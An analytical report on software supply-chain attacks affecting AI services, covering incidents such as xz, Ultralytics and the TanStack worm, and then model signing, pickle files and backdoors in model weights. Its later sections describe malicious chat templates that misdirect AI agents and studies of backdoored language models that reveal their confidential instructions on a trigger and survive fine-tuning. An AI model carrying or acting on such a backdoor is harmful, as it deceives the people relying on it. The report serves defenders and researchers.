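In December 2022, someone attacked users of PyTorch without stealing credentials. PyTorch's developers publish a test version every night, and the Linux version needed a package called torchtriton, which they hosted on their own download server. The attacker registered the same name on PyPI. Python's installer gave the copy on PyPI priority, so people who installed the nightly version between 25 and 30 December got the attacker's package. It could copy SSH keys and other files from their machines. PyTorch's stable releases were not affected.

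This was a case of dependency confusion. An SBOM would have correctly listed torchtriton, but CISA's minimum elements have no field for the registry that supplied a file. The entry could therefore have looked ordinary unless the SBOM's author recorded the download location or someone compared the hash with that of PyTorch's copy. The registry signature that McCann proposes deals with this problem directly.

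PyPI had no attestations in 2022. If PyTorch had signed torchtriton by some other means, and the installer had required PyTorch's signature, the installer would have rejected the fake package. After the attack, the developers renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI, which fixed this vulnerability without new cryptography. They had learned of the attack on its fifth day, so a strictly enforced one-day delay before installing new releases might not have prevented it.

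### Ultralytics

Attackers used two different methods against Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision package, within four days in December 2024, and only one of them left a gap in the package's provenance evidence.

First, an outsider tampered with the project's build pipeline through a poisoned cache. The pipeline published version 8.3.41 with a hidden cryptocurrency miner and attached a valid attestation naming the official repository and the expected release script. A user noticed that the package on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub, and the release was removed after about twelve hours. The developers then published 8.3.42 as a replacement, but it contained the same malware because the pipeline was still compromised.

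Two days later, the attacker uploaded versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 with a stolen publishing token. The project had moved to trusted publishing and no longer needed the token, but nobody had revoked it. These are the two uploads that Santos-Grueiro's replay flagged, because they had no attestations.

According to PyPI's analysis of the attack, the attestations helped the investigation. Those for the first two malicious versions tied the files to particular runs of the official pipeline, so investigators knew to look for tampering in the build. The second two had no attestations, which indicated a stolen token. This evidence is useful because a project that misjudges how an attacker got in may publish another poisoned release, as Ultralytics did. But it came after users had installed the malware. The SBOM entries for all four versions would have looked normal until the advisories came out.

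### axios

On 31 March 2026, a week after the first LiteLLM attack, an attacker took over the npm account of the lead maintainer of axios, a JavaScript package that programs use to send web requests. The attacker published two malicious versions by hand, and security firms spotted them within hours. The optional pnpm rule described earlier would have blocked both, because axios already had a release from a trusted publisher.

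One of the two, 0.30.4, belonged to an older release line. Santos-Grueiro notes that npm lists the same publishing account for it as for the maintainers' genuine 0.30.3. A user who compared it only with its predecessor on that line would have seen nothing unusual.

The malware also reached OpenAI, which disclosed that an automated job in its signing process for macOS applications had downloaded and run a malicious version of axios. The job had access to the certificate that Macs use to verify that an application comes from OpenAI. A thief could have used the certificate to sign malware that would pass every signature check as a genuine OpenAI application. The company found no evidence that anyone had stolen it, but replaced it as a precaution. As with Trivy, an SBOM for the finished application would not necessarily have listed the package that put it at risk.

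### xz

The xz attacker was a maintainer and so needed no stolen credential. Xz is a set of compression tools and a library found on nearly every Linux system, including those that run most AI services. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years and gained the right to publish releases. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 with a backdoor that could let whoever controlled it into machines through SSH, the standard remote-login system.

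Jia Tan hid most of the backdoor in the public repository, in binary files disguised as test data. The script that activated it was only in the release archive, the packaged source code that Linux distributions download.

An SBOM would have recorded xz 5.6.1 with the correct producer and hash. The signatures on the releases were also genuine, because Jia Tan was entitled to sign them.

Build provenance would have made the attack harder to hide. If Linux distributions had accepted only archives that a hosted platform built from the public repository, Jia Tan could not have added an extra script by hand. But as a maintainer, Jia Tan could have committed the script to the repository under a harmless description, as with the test files. The archive would then have had accurate provenance and still contained the backdoor.

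Level 4 of the Source Track might have added an obstacle, but the second reviewer would have been Lasse Collin, the original maintainer, who already trusted Jia Tan and could not have judged a compressed test file by looking at it. The track also covers only the repository, which did not contain the activating script. Its main use would have been to provide a reliable record of who added what.

The result of rebuilding xz would have depended on the source used. A distribution that rebuilt its package from the release archive would have reproduced the backdoor and found that the two builds matched. One that built from the repository would have got the disguised test files but no working backdoor. Comparing the archive with the repository would have exposed the extra script, but archives for software like xz normally include generated files that aren't in the repository, so a reviewer would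 have had to pick the script out from many innocent differences.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while investigating why SSH logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He published his findings on 29 March, five weeks after the first malicious release. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable Debian release that cautious organisations run. Waiting a day or a week to install new releases would have made no difference. Debian's much slower schedule protected users of the stable release, though, as usual, it left them with older software.

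### What the cases can't show

Reports like these exist only when an attack gets far enough to cause trouble and somebody finds it. If an installer rejects a package with the wrong signer, or a reviewer turns down a suspicious change, there is usually nothing to publish. Jensen and Wang mention the change that the attacker couldn't get approved in October only because the attacker later succeeded by another route. Undiscovered backdoors go unreported too. Counting reported cases therefore can't show how often SBOMs, provenance or signatures work.

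The known cases probably also make detection look faster than it is. Malware that steals passwords from thousands of machines tends to attract attention within hours, while the xz backdoor was quiet and went unnoticed for weeks. Santos-Grueiro's 12 attacks exclude any in which the attacker controlled the build pipeline, such as the first half of the Ultralytics attack.

Early reports can also be wrong. LiteLLM first suspected in October that the GitHub tokens had leaked through an internal server's logs, and news articles repeated this before the company traced the leak to the unrevoked key. Several of the most detailed accounts come from firms that sell protection against such attacks. Their technical findings largely agree, but their claims about their own products need separate evidence.

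The table applies the three tests to each attack. "Reveal" and "stop" refer to the evidence that existed before anyone had published a warning.

| Case | List: would a complete SBOM name it? | Reveal: was there a warning sign? | Stop: could a check have refused it? | Who found it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly, 2022 | Yes, under the genuine name | Only in the hash and download location | Only a check of the registry or of PyTorch's own hash | PyTorch learned of it on the fifth day |
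| xz, 2024 | Yes | Not in the signature; the archive had an extra script | No | An engineer with slow logins, after five weeks |
| Ultralytics, through the pipeline, 2024 | Yes | Not in the attestation; the package differed from its source | Only a comparison with the source | A user, within about twelve hours |
| Ultralytics, with a stolen token, 2024 | Yes | Yes, the attestation was missing | Yes, a rule requiring attestations | Within hours |
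| LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM yes, Trivy no | Not in attestations, which it had never had; the package differed from its source | Only a comparison with the source | A developer whose computer crashed, after 69 minutes |
| axios, March 2026 | Yes, but not where only a build job used it | Yes, weaker evidence than before | Yes, pnpm's optional rule | Security firms, within hours |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Yes | Not in the signature; the package differed from its source | Only a careful comparison with the source | A security firm, within about 80 minutes |

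## An attack whose packages carried valid provenance

On 11 May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages through their project's own build pipeline. The provenance on these packages had a valid signature and correctly named the official repository and release script. An installer that checked the signature, the builder and the repository would have accepted all 84.

The packages belong to TanStack, a family of free JavaScript libraries for building websites. One of them, react-router, is downloaded more than 3 million times a week, according to SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026). An AI service with a web interface could therefore easily contain it. In *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, Kurmi (2026) attributes the attack to TeamPCP, the group that had attacked LiteLLM in March.

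### How outside code reached the release

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project on GitHub by opening a *pull request*, and many projects run automatic checks on it before anyone reads it. One of TanStack's checks measured how a change would affect the size of its packages, which required building the outsider's code. The check shared a cache with the release pipeline. According to TanStack's *Postmortem*, the developer who wrote the check had seen the danger and gave it read-only permissions, but on GitHub those permissions don't prevent a check from writing to the cache.

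The attack took about eight and a half hours (all times are UTC):

1. At 10:49 the attacker opened a pull request, and at 11:11 added malicious code to it. The size check ran that code.
2. At 11:29 the check saved a poisoned cache under the name that the release pipeline would look for. Two minutes later the attacker emptied the pull request and closed it.
3. At 19:15 a maintainer accepted a harmless change from someone else, which started a release. The pipeline loaded the cache and ran the attacker's code.
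4. That code took the pipeline's identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish straight to npm at 19:20. A second release run did the same at 19:26.

The attacker didn't need a stolen npm password or a change to the release script. The malicious packages fetched code from an address that begins with the name of TanStack's repository. The official advisory, republished as OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), explains that GitHub also serves code from other people's copies of a repository under the original's address. The attacker needed only a copy, which anyone can make, so SafeDep seems to have been wrong to conclude from the address that the attacker could write to TanStack's repository.

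### What each check would have found

The provenance accurately named TanStack's repository, its main branch, its release script and GitHub's hosted build machines, because the malicious code had run there. Sigstore also worked as designed, because the token it received was genuine. Neither the provenance nor Sigstore could record that the code using the token had come from someone outside the project.

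| Check | Result for the malicious versions |
|---|---|
| Signature on the provenance | Valid |
| Expected builder, repository and script | All correct |
| pnpm's optional rule against weaker evidence | Accepted, since the trusted publisher was the same as before |
| SBOM compared with a vulnerability database | No match until the advisory came out, nearly five hours later |
| Package compared with its source | A large extra file |
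| Outcome of the release run | Failed |
| Strict one-day wait | Refused for a day, by which time the warning was public |

Comparing the package with its source would have been easy in this case. Kurmi compared one malicious version with a clean one and found that the malicious version had 124 files instead of 101 and was 3.2 megabytes instead of 0.9. Most of the added size came from a single file of scrambled code that the project's settings should have kept out of the package.

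An SBOM made afterwards from the installed files would have listed the infected version of react-router, but not the package that ran the attacker's code. The TanStack packages pulled in that package as an optional dependency, which npm tries to install but can do without. The attacker made it run the code and then report a failure, so npm discarded it.

### Mistral AI and Guardrails AI

The malware was a worm. It searched each infected machine for credentials, looked up which packages the credentials' owner maintained, and published infected versions of those too. SafeDep counted 404 malicious versions across more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages.

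Three of the npm packages came from Mistral, a French AI company, and connect programs to its models. Mistral (2026) traced the problem to a developer's infected device and said its wider infrastructure was unaffected. The nine malicious npm versions didn't work, because they tried to start a missing file. SafeDep found that the file had a TanStack name, so the attacker had probably reused a template without finishing the edits.

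Mistral's Python package was more dangerous. Version 2.4.6 was on PyPI for about three hours, and on Linux it began stealing credentials as soon as a program imported it. According to GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), Mistral's repository had no tag, commit or release run for that version, and the upload bypassed the trusted publishing that Mistral normally used. A monitor could have raised an alarm just by checking whether the version had a tag.

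Guardrails AI makes a Python package that checks the output of language models. CIRCL's *GHSA-XMPW-2VMM-P4P6* (2026), an entry in a database run by Luxembourg's incident-response centre, says that a malicious version 0.10.1 appeared on PyPI at about 01:00 on 12 May and that researchers identified it within about two hours. The security company Gurucul, citing the project's own advisory, reports that the attacker had stolen an employee's GitHub token. The attacker used the token to run automated jobs that exposed the project's deployment secrets, then used those secrets to publish the malicious version. SafeDep compared the package with the previous version and found 15 lines added to one file, in plain text.

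### Which attestations were genuine

The evidence that the malicious packages carried valid provenance is clear for TanStack. Kurmi reprints the provenance from one of the packages, and SLSA agrees that the signatures were valid. The later victims are less well documented.

Kurmi reports that the worm could also request Sigstore certificates and write provenance for other packages it infected. On 19 May the same campaign hit 314 packages belonging to one npm account, most of them connected with AntV, a set of charting tools. Chainguard's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack* found that only some of these packages could produce signed provenance, and only when they ran inside a build pipeline that issues identity tokens. They could not do so on a developer's laptop, which has no such token to steal.

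| Packages | How the attacker published | Attestation |
|---|---|---|
| TanStack, npm | Through the official pipeline | Valid, with the expected identity |
| Mistral AI, npm | With access from a developer's device | None reported, and a valid one is unlikely |
| Mistral AI, PyPI | Outside the official pipeline | None reported, and the official release run can't have produced one |
| Guardrails AI, PyPI | With stolen deployment secrets | None reported |
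| AntV and others, npm, 19 May | Through a maintainer's account | Some could produce a valid one from inside a pipeline |

Mistral's advisory doesn't mention attestations, so the rows for Mistral are based on how the attacker published the packages. If Mistral's earlier Python releases had attestations, the lack of one for 2.4.6 would have been a warning sign.

The worm's provenance had real signatures, and the certificate named whichever pipeline the worm was running in. Chainguard and The Hacker News (2026) both call the provenance forged, which suggests that it would fail a check, but neither describes an attestation that failed verification. The Hacker News also quotes a better description from the security firm Endor Labs, which says the attestation shows where the package was built but "does not prove the build was authorized".

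That difference affects which checks are worth making. If the worm ran in one project's pipeline and signed another project's package there, the certificate would name the wrong pipeline, and an installer that checked it against the expected pipeline would refuse the package. TanStack's packages would have passed that check because their certificates named the right pipeline.

### OpenAI replaces its certificates again

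OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware reached two employees' devices. It then got into some of the source code repositories those employees could access and stole what OpenAI calls limited credential material. The company found no sign that the attacker had reached customer data or production systems, altered OpenAI's software or used the stolen credentials. OpenAI hired an outside forensics firm to investigate, but wrote the published account itself.

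The affected repositories contained the certificates that OpenAI used to sign its applications for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. OpenAI replaced the certificates and told Mac users to update by 12 June, when it would revoke the old macOS certificate. It had already replaced its macOS certificate weeks earlier, after the axios attack.

Leaving a possibly stolen certificate valid for another month carried limited risk because Macs don't rely on the signature alone. By default they also require *notarization*, a separate approval from Apple, and OpenAI had arranged for Apple to refuse new approvals under the old certificate. A thief could still have signed malware as OpenAI, but a Mac would have blocked it unless its owner deliberately overrode the warning.

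After the axios incident, OpenAI had also begun setting up its employees' machines to reject packages below a minimum age, and adding software that checks provenance. The two devices didn't have the new settings yet. OpenAI says the settings would have prevented the download. That is plausible, but only because the age limit would have blocked the package, since a provenance check would probably have approved it.

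The attack also affected other companies. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says that the company's breach stayed within its GitHub environment.

### Level 2 or Level 3?

Kurmi wrote on the day of the attack that the packages had valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance. Other reports, including Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, repeated the claim. If it were true, SLSA's highest build level would have failed against the kind of tampering it is supposed to prevent.

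SLSA replied that npm's built-in provenance meets only Level 2. This is right, and SLSA wasn't changing its standard after the attack, since GitHub also rates its ordinary attestations at Level 2. The record that Kurmi reprints lists a builder but no level, so the reader has to know how well that builder keeps its builds apart. GitHub's builder didn't keep them apart in this attack. One run had poisoned another's cache, and code inside the build could reach the identity used for signing, both of which Level 3 forbids.

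SLSA also claims that Level 3 isolation would have blocked this route. This is true almost by definition, because a platform that let one build poison another's cache wouldn't qualify for Level 3. It is less clear that TanStack would have been protected by the usual way of reaching Level 3 on GitHub, which is to build with a shared reusable workflow. A workflow that signed in a separate job could have kept the malware away from the signing identity. But if it still loaded dependencies from the repository's cache, the malware could have altered the files before they were signed, and the provenance would again have been valid. SLSA advises projects to choose a builder that isolates caches, but it doesn't say whether current reusable workflows do so.

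The reply is also confusing about Level 2. SLSA writes in one passage that a Level 2 platform signs provenance from its control plane, out of the build's reach, and in another that Level 2 builders generate provenance "within the build's own trust context". The second description fits the TanStack attack much better, because the attacker's code obtained the certificate from inside the build. A buyer who read only the first description would expect more protection than npm's provenance gives.

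SLSA concedes that a user who checked for the expected builder, repository and script would have found all three. It says that once an attacker's code is running inside a trusted pipeline, no policy on the resulting attestation can make up for it. The careless check on pull requests, where the attack began, is outside SLSA's scope at every level. Even at Level 3, users would have been trusting much the same people as before if TanStack's maintainers had written the shared workflow themselves.

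SLSA includes no estimate of how many projects could reach Level 3. Solarin and colleagues found that at most 6.6% of the packages on any registry they studied had an attestation of any kind, which puts a rough upper limit on how many projects have reached it. Many more probably could, because any project that builds on GitHub can call a shared workflow. They would have to give up some control over the release script, which is harder for a project like TanStack that publishes dozens of packages from one repository than for one with a single package and a simple build.

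Until many more projects make the change, an agency can't require Level 3 of the packages it installs. It could ask its own contractors for Level 3, and ask whether their release builds load a cache that other jobs can write to.

### Two failed runs

TanStack had no alerts for its own releases and learned of the attack from outsiders. The summary in its postmortem credits Kurmi, who works for the security firm StepSecurity, with the discovery, while the timeline credits someone with the username carlini, who posted a detailed public report. The two may have found the malware independently. The postmortem says detection took 20 minutes, but its timeline puts the public report at about 19:50, half an hour after the first malicious upload.

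Another security firm, Socket, says its scanner flagged every malicious version within six minutes, according to Appwrite. As with similar claims about LiteLLM, this detection would have protected only people using the scanner.

npm doesn't let developers withdraw a version that other packages depend on, so TanStack could only attach a warning to most of the malicious versions and ask npm's staff to remove them. According to the postmortem, this delayed their removal by hours.

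A much earlier sign of the attack was that both release runs failed, because the malware broke TanStack's tests. The pipeline therefore skipped its publishing step, yet 84 new versions appeared on npm. A run that fails its tests should never publish packages, and according to SLSA, an alert for this would have exposed the attack within minutes. Anyone could have used the provenance to identify the run and look up how it ended, but standard tools for checking provenance don't do this.

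npm couldn't simply have refused the uploads on these grounds. The first set arrived eight seconds before its run ended and the second set six seconds before, so at the moment of publishing neither run had failed yet. The check has to come afterwards, either from a monitor or from an installer that waits before accepting new releases.

This signal also depends on the attacker making a mistake. TanStack counts the broken tests as luck, and says a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. If the tests had worked, both runs would have ended normally, without the signal. Comparing the packages with their source would still have revealed the attack. So would an independent rebuild, because the rebuilder's machine wouldn't have used TanStack's cache.

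In its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, the US government treated the attack as an ordinary flaw. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-45321* reproduces the entry, which lists an "unspecified vulnerability" in TanStack and sets a deadline of 10 June for applying the fix or ceasing to use the product. A month is a normal time to fix an accidental flaw, but it is far too long for malware that steals passwords during installation, when the urgent task is replacing every password the machine could reach.

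### What changed afterwards

TanStack emptied all its caches on the evening of the attack and rewrote the size check. VPN Central's *TanStack npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack Targeting CI Credentials* reports that TanStack then stopped using a package cache in its release pipeline and removed the setting that had let the size check run outsiders' code with the project's privileges. These two changes close the route the attacker used. TanStack also pinned every outside build script to an exact version and required stronger two-factor login. Stronger logins wouldn't have helped in May, because nobody had logged in as a TanStack developer, but each of the seven people who could publish was a possible target. According to heise's *After cyberattacks*, TanStack also considered restricting who can open pull requests, which would protect the project but turn away some of its volunteers.

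The cache problem isn't unique to TanStack. Security researcher Adnan Khan described it in 2024, and according to the postmortem, it is a known issue in GitHub's design that each project has to work around. Thousands of projects can't all be expected to know about it, so a change by GitHub would do far more good than TanStack's repairs.

TanStack also complains about trusted publishing itself. Once a project has set it up, any code that runs in the pipeline can publish, and nobody has to approve each release. The technology site devtake reports that GitHub outlined a plan for *staged publishing*, with a review period before a release becomes available, although GitHub may have been working on this before the attack. Staged publishing could well have helped in May, when a maintainer would have seen 84 unexpected versions waiting for approval. It would do less against an attacker with several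 stolen identities, as in LiteLLM's October attack.

By September, npm had enabled some protections by default and left others for users to turn on, according to *npm Supply Chain Attack Mitigation That Actually Works* (Aleinikov, 2026). Malicious packages with valid provenance continued to appear. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten more such versions of a single package on 28 August. On 21 September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) described another compromised npm package with valid trusted-publishing provenance.

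## Model weights and training data as dependencies

An AI system depends on trained models and datasets as well as code. An agency can check that a model file is the one its supplier released, but it mostly has to rely on the supplier's account of what went into the training. If someone trains a harmful behaviour into a model before its release, checking the hash, the signature and the record of the model's origins won't reveal it, because all three will be intact.

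### What a code inventory leaves out

A language model's behaviour comes mainly from its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The program that runs a model is fairly short and works with many sets of weights, so two services with identical packages can behave quite differently. An SBOM for the letter-sorting service might list PyTorch, Transformers and examplelib but not the model, since CISA's general minimum elements let authors omit files that aren't code.

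Few organisations train a large model from scratch. Most start with an *open-weight* model, one whose weights anyone can download, and many *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on their own examples. Others may then modify the result and republish it. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face, the best-known model hub. Users had added more than 1.1 million of them in 2025.

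Datasets are dependencies too, because anyone who can slip examples into the training data can change how the model behaves without touching its code. Some model files can also run code when a program loads them, so a file that staff think of as data may act as a program.

### The G7's fifty fields

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* on 12 May 2026 to cover model weights and training data. The group consists of the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, working with the European Commission. Its guidance adds 50 fields to those of an ordinary SBOM, grouped into seven clusters.

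| Cluster | Fields | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The SBOM itself, including its author, signature and the tool that wrote it |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole AI system: its components, its producer and how data moves between them and outside services |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, hash, lineage, training and licence |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Each dataset's source, hash, contents, sensitivity and licence |
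| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a list of its hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Protections, certifications and links to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime |

The guidance is voluntary, but some companies may have to gather much of the information anyway. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes that the information overlaps with the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

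SBOM formats can already describe models and data. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) reports that CycloneDX added fields for both in June 2023 and that its main rival, SPDX, followed in 2024. But several of the G7 fields accept a link to a web page instead of the information itself. A program can't easily compare such pages, and a producer can edit one later without changing the SBOM.

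### Which fields a recipient can check

| Field | What it contains | Can the recipient check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | A fingerprint of the weights or another model file | Yes, if it has the file; no, if the model runs on the vendor's servers |
| Model producer | The organisations that trained or fine-tuned the model | Partly: a signature can confirm who released the file, but not who worked on it earlier |
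| Lineage | The models it came from, and known models derived from it | Partly, by comparing its weights with those of a suspected parent |
| Training properties | The training methods, often as a link | Hardly at all; it has to take the producer's word |
| Dataset hash and provenance | A fingerprint of the dataset, and who collected it and how | It can check a dataset that it holds, but not that the producer used it |

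The hash is the easiest field to check, but the guidance doesn't settle what to hash, listing the weights, the model file or "other model related artifacts" as options. A large model often comes as dozens of files, so a single hash may leave most of them uncovered. The hash also can't show that two models are related, because even light fine-tuning produces a completely different hash.

Lineage matters a great deal to governments, but it has no field of its own. The G7 group put it in the model's description, alongside capabilities and limitations. The metadata cluster's field for dependency relationships is a better place for it, because that field can record that one component derives largely from another, and a program can search it.

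A recipient with the weights of two models can often test a claim that one was derived from the other, since fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. This doesn't work for *distillation*, in which developers train a new model on another model's answers, because the new model's weights need not resemble the other's.

Repeating a large model's training to check the training record would be prohibitively expensive and probably wouldn't produce an identical file. Erfan and colleagues describe research tools that create evidence during the training run instead. One, AIBoMGen, signs a bill of materials that includes hashes of the datasets. Others, including Laminator and AICert, use protected hardware to attest to the record, much as Kettle does for software builds. These tools could give good evidence of which data a producer used, but somebody would still have to examine the data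 for poisoned examples.

### Bills of materials on Hugging Face

To measure how much of this information is public, Erfan and colleagues ran a free tool from OWASP, a software-security foundation, on the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The tool generates an AI bill of materials from a model's public page and scores the bill's completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.3, and the highest was 68.7.

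| Information | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Name and identifier | 100% |
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a source repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| A meaningful description | 0.2% |
| Information about training | 0% |

The scores are generous in that every model gets 20 points for basic fields, such as the file format and its version, which don't describe the model. They are probably too harsh about training information. The tool found none on any of nearly 98,000 model pages, which is hard to believe, so it probably failed to extract it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's methods may affect which fields appear.

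Among models whose page links to a research paper, 65% named a dataset, compared with 35% of other models. These entries are the uploader's claims, and the study measured only whether a field was filled in, not whether it was true. The fields it reports don't include a hash of the weights, which is the only item a recipient could check on their own.

A government contractor could provide much better documentation than a volunteer's web page. But a contractor that starts from a public model can't supply training information that the original developer never published.

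### Signing a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard way to sign models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain how it works:

1. The signing program hashes every file in the model's package, such as the weights, the settings and the *tokenizer*, which splits text into pieces for the model. It can include datasets too.
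2. It puts the hashes in a list and signs the whole list once.
3. It saves the list and signature in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
4. The recipient hashes the files again, compares the results with the list and checks the signature.

This solves the problem of a single hash covering only one of many files. The publisher can sign with a company certificate, an ordinary key or Sigstore. With Sigstore, the recipient again has to know which identity to expect.

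A valid signature shows who published the model and that nobody has changed it since. OpenSSF points out that nothing on a public hub shows whether an uploaded model matches what its developers intended during training. It plans to add information such as training data sources to the signed file, but these would still be the publisher's own claims.

NVIDIA says in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. One example is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that the copy came from NVIDIA, but users have to trust NVIDIA to have obtained the right weights from Meta. NVIDIA also tells users to download the certificate for checking signatures from the catalogue's web service. An attacker who controlled that service could replace the model, its signature and the certificate together, so an agency should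 get the certificate separately or keep an earlier copy.

OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a more automatic prototype, in which Google's hub, Kaggle, signed each model during upload using the uploader's Kaggle identity. This would help users tell Meta's account from an impostor's, but it wouldn't protect them if someone had stolen the real account.

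No one seems to have published what share of the models on any large public hub are signed. NVIDIA doesn't say how many customers check signatures.

### Code inside model files

Many model files use *pickle*, Python's general format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can include running other code. A malicious file can therefore attack a machine as soon as a program loads it. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the security firm JFrog had found such files on public model hubs by 2024.

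Scanners can look for these instructions. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that Hugging Face scans for malware and suspicious pickle files, and also uses scanners from JFrog and Protect AI. As with any malware scanner, a clean result is only moderate evidence that a file is safe.

Avoiding pickle is safer. Hugging Face developed an alternative called *safetensors*, which stores the weights as labeled numbers and contains no instructions to run. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) says it became the default in 2023, but that only 6.6% of models released with weights use it. That figure seems inconsistent with the later snapshot by Erfan and colleagues, who list safetensors among the hub's dominant technologies. Either way, an agency can see which format a file uses and require safetensors in its contracts.

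A model whose weights are stored in a safe format can still come with harmful code. Many chat models include a *chat template*, a small program that arranges the user's text and the operator's instructions before the model receives them. A harmful template can alter the model's answers or misdirect an AI agent without changing the weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) found that such templates passed the automated security scans on the largest open-weight hub.

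Staff can at least read the template they received and compare it with the original developer's. An OpenSSF signature covers the template if it was in the package when the publisher signed.

### Behaviour trained into the weights

A *backdoor* in the weights is a hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker has chosen. The file contains no malicious instructions for a scanner to find, because the behaviour comes from the same numbers that produce the model's normal outputs. The table compares the two threats, assuming the attacker acts before the publisher hashes and signs the model.

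| Check | Malicious code in the file | Backdoor in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hash and signature | Valid | Valid |
| Lineage record | Correct | Correct |
| File scanner | May find it | Finds nothing |
| Safetensors | Prevents code in the weights file from running | No effect |
| Ordinary accuracy test | May look normal | May look normal |

If someone altered the weights after signing, the hash and signature would no longer match. This is the case that model signing handles well.

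An organisation might hope to remove a backdoor by fine-tuning the model on its own trusted data. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested this on a model with a hidden behaviour that made it reveal its confidential instructions under a chosen condition. After the model was fine-tuned on the unrelated task of sorting news articles, the behaviour still appeared about 40% of the time when the condition occurred. The model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, almost the same as the 91.68% of a model fine-tuned from a clean base.

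This was a laboratory attack on one task, and fine-tuning did weaken it, so the 40% figure may not apply to other backdoors or to longer fine-tuning. The accuracy figures are more worrying, because an agency would probably use a very similar test to decide whether to accept a model.

*Model-as-a-Trojan* argues that no file format or scanner can find such a behaviour until the condition occurs. Other methods may do better. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) covers 18 model versions from many families and combines four methods: comparing weights, searching for conditions that set off odd behaviour, examining the model's internal activity and reading its answers in context. In one of its experiments, the altered model differed from the original in only about two of every million stored numbers.

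Comparison with a clean copy would show even a change that small, but there may be no clean copy if the original developer trained the behaviour in. The other methods can produce evidence of a backdoor, but they can't easily rule one out, because the examiners may never try the condition that triggers it.

### A ministry's foreign model

Suppose a ministry runs its own letter-sorting service on a model that a local contractor fine-tuned. The contractor started from ExampleLM-8B, an invented open-weight model from a company in another country. A shortened entry might look like this:

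```
MODEL ENTRY
Name:        letter-model 2.0
Producers:   local contractor (fine-tuning); ExampleLM (original training)
Hash:        SHA-256  7be2...90fd
Lineage:     fine-tuned from ExampleLM-8B
Training:    supervised fine-tuning; link to model card
Dataset 1:   40,000 past letters, labelled by ministry staff
Dataset 2:   ExampleLM's original training data: unknown
```

The ministry can hash its file and confirm that the hash matches the entry. The hash won't match that of the public ExampleLM-8B, because fine-tuning changed the weights. The ministry could ask the contractor to deliver its work as an *adapter*, a small separate file of adjustments that leaves the original model unchanged. It could then compare the original model's hash with the published hash, if there is one.

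The producer field gives two company names but no country. None of the 50 G7 fields is for recording a country, so the ministry has to find out for itself where ExampleLM is based and who controls it.

The lineage entry would be most useful if researchers reported a hidden behaviour in ExampleLM-8B. The ministry could then search its records for every service built on that model, as it would for a flawed package. This works only if its contractors have named the original model honestly, which the ministry could test by comparing weights.

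The ministry can check the training data that came from its own letters for errors or suspicious additions. The entry shows only that the contractor doesn't know what was in the original training data.

Every line of this entry could be correct even if ExampleLM-8B contained a backdoor. The harm a backdoor could do would depend largely on what the ministry lets the model do. If the service accepts only the name of one of 20 departments as an answer, the model can send letters to the wrong office but do little else. A model that can open files and send emails is far more dangerous. The G7 group thought a field for a system's autonomy could help people assess the damage from a compromise but decided not to add one, so the ministry would have to record that information itself.

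### Why governments ask about origin

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the evidence from the first 20 or so pages of the House report. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model, which an accurate lineage entry would have disclosed from the start.

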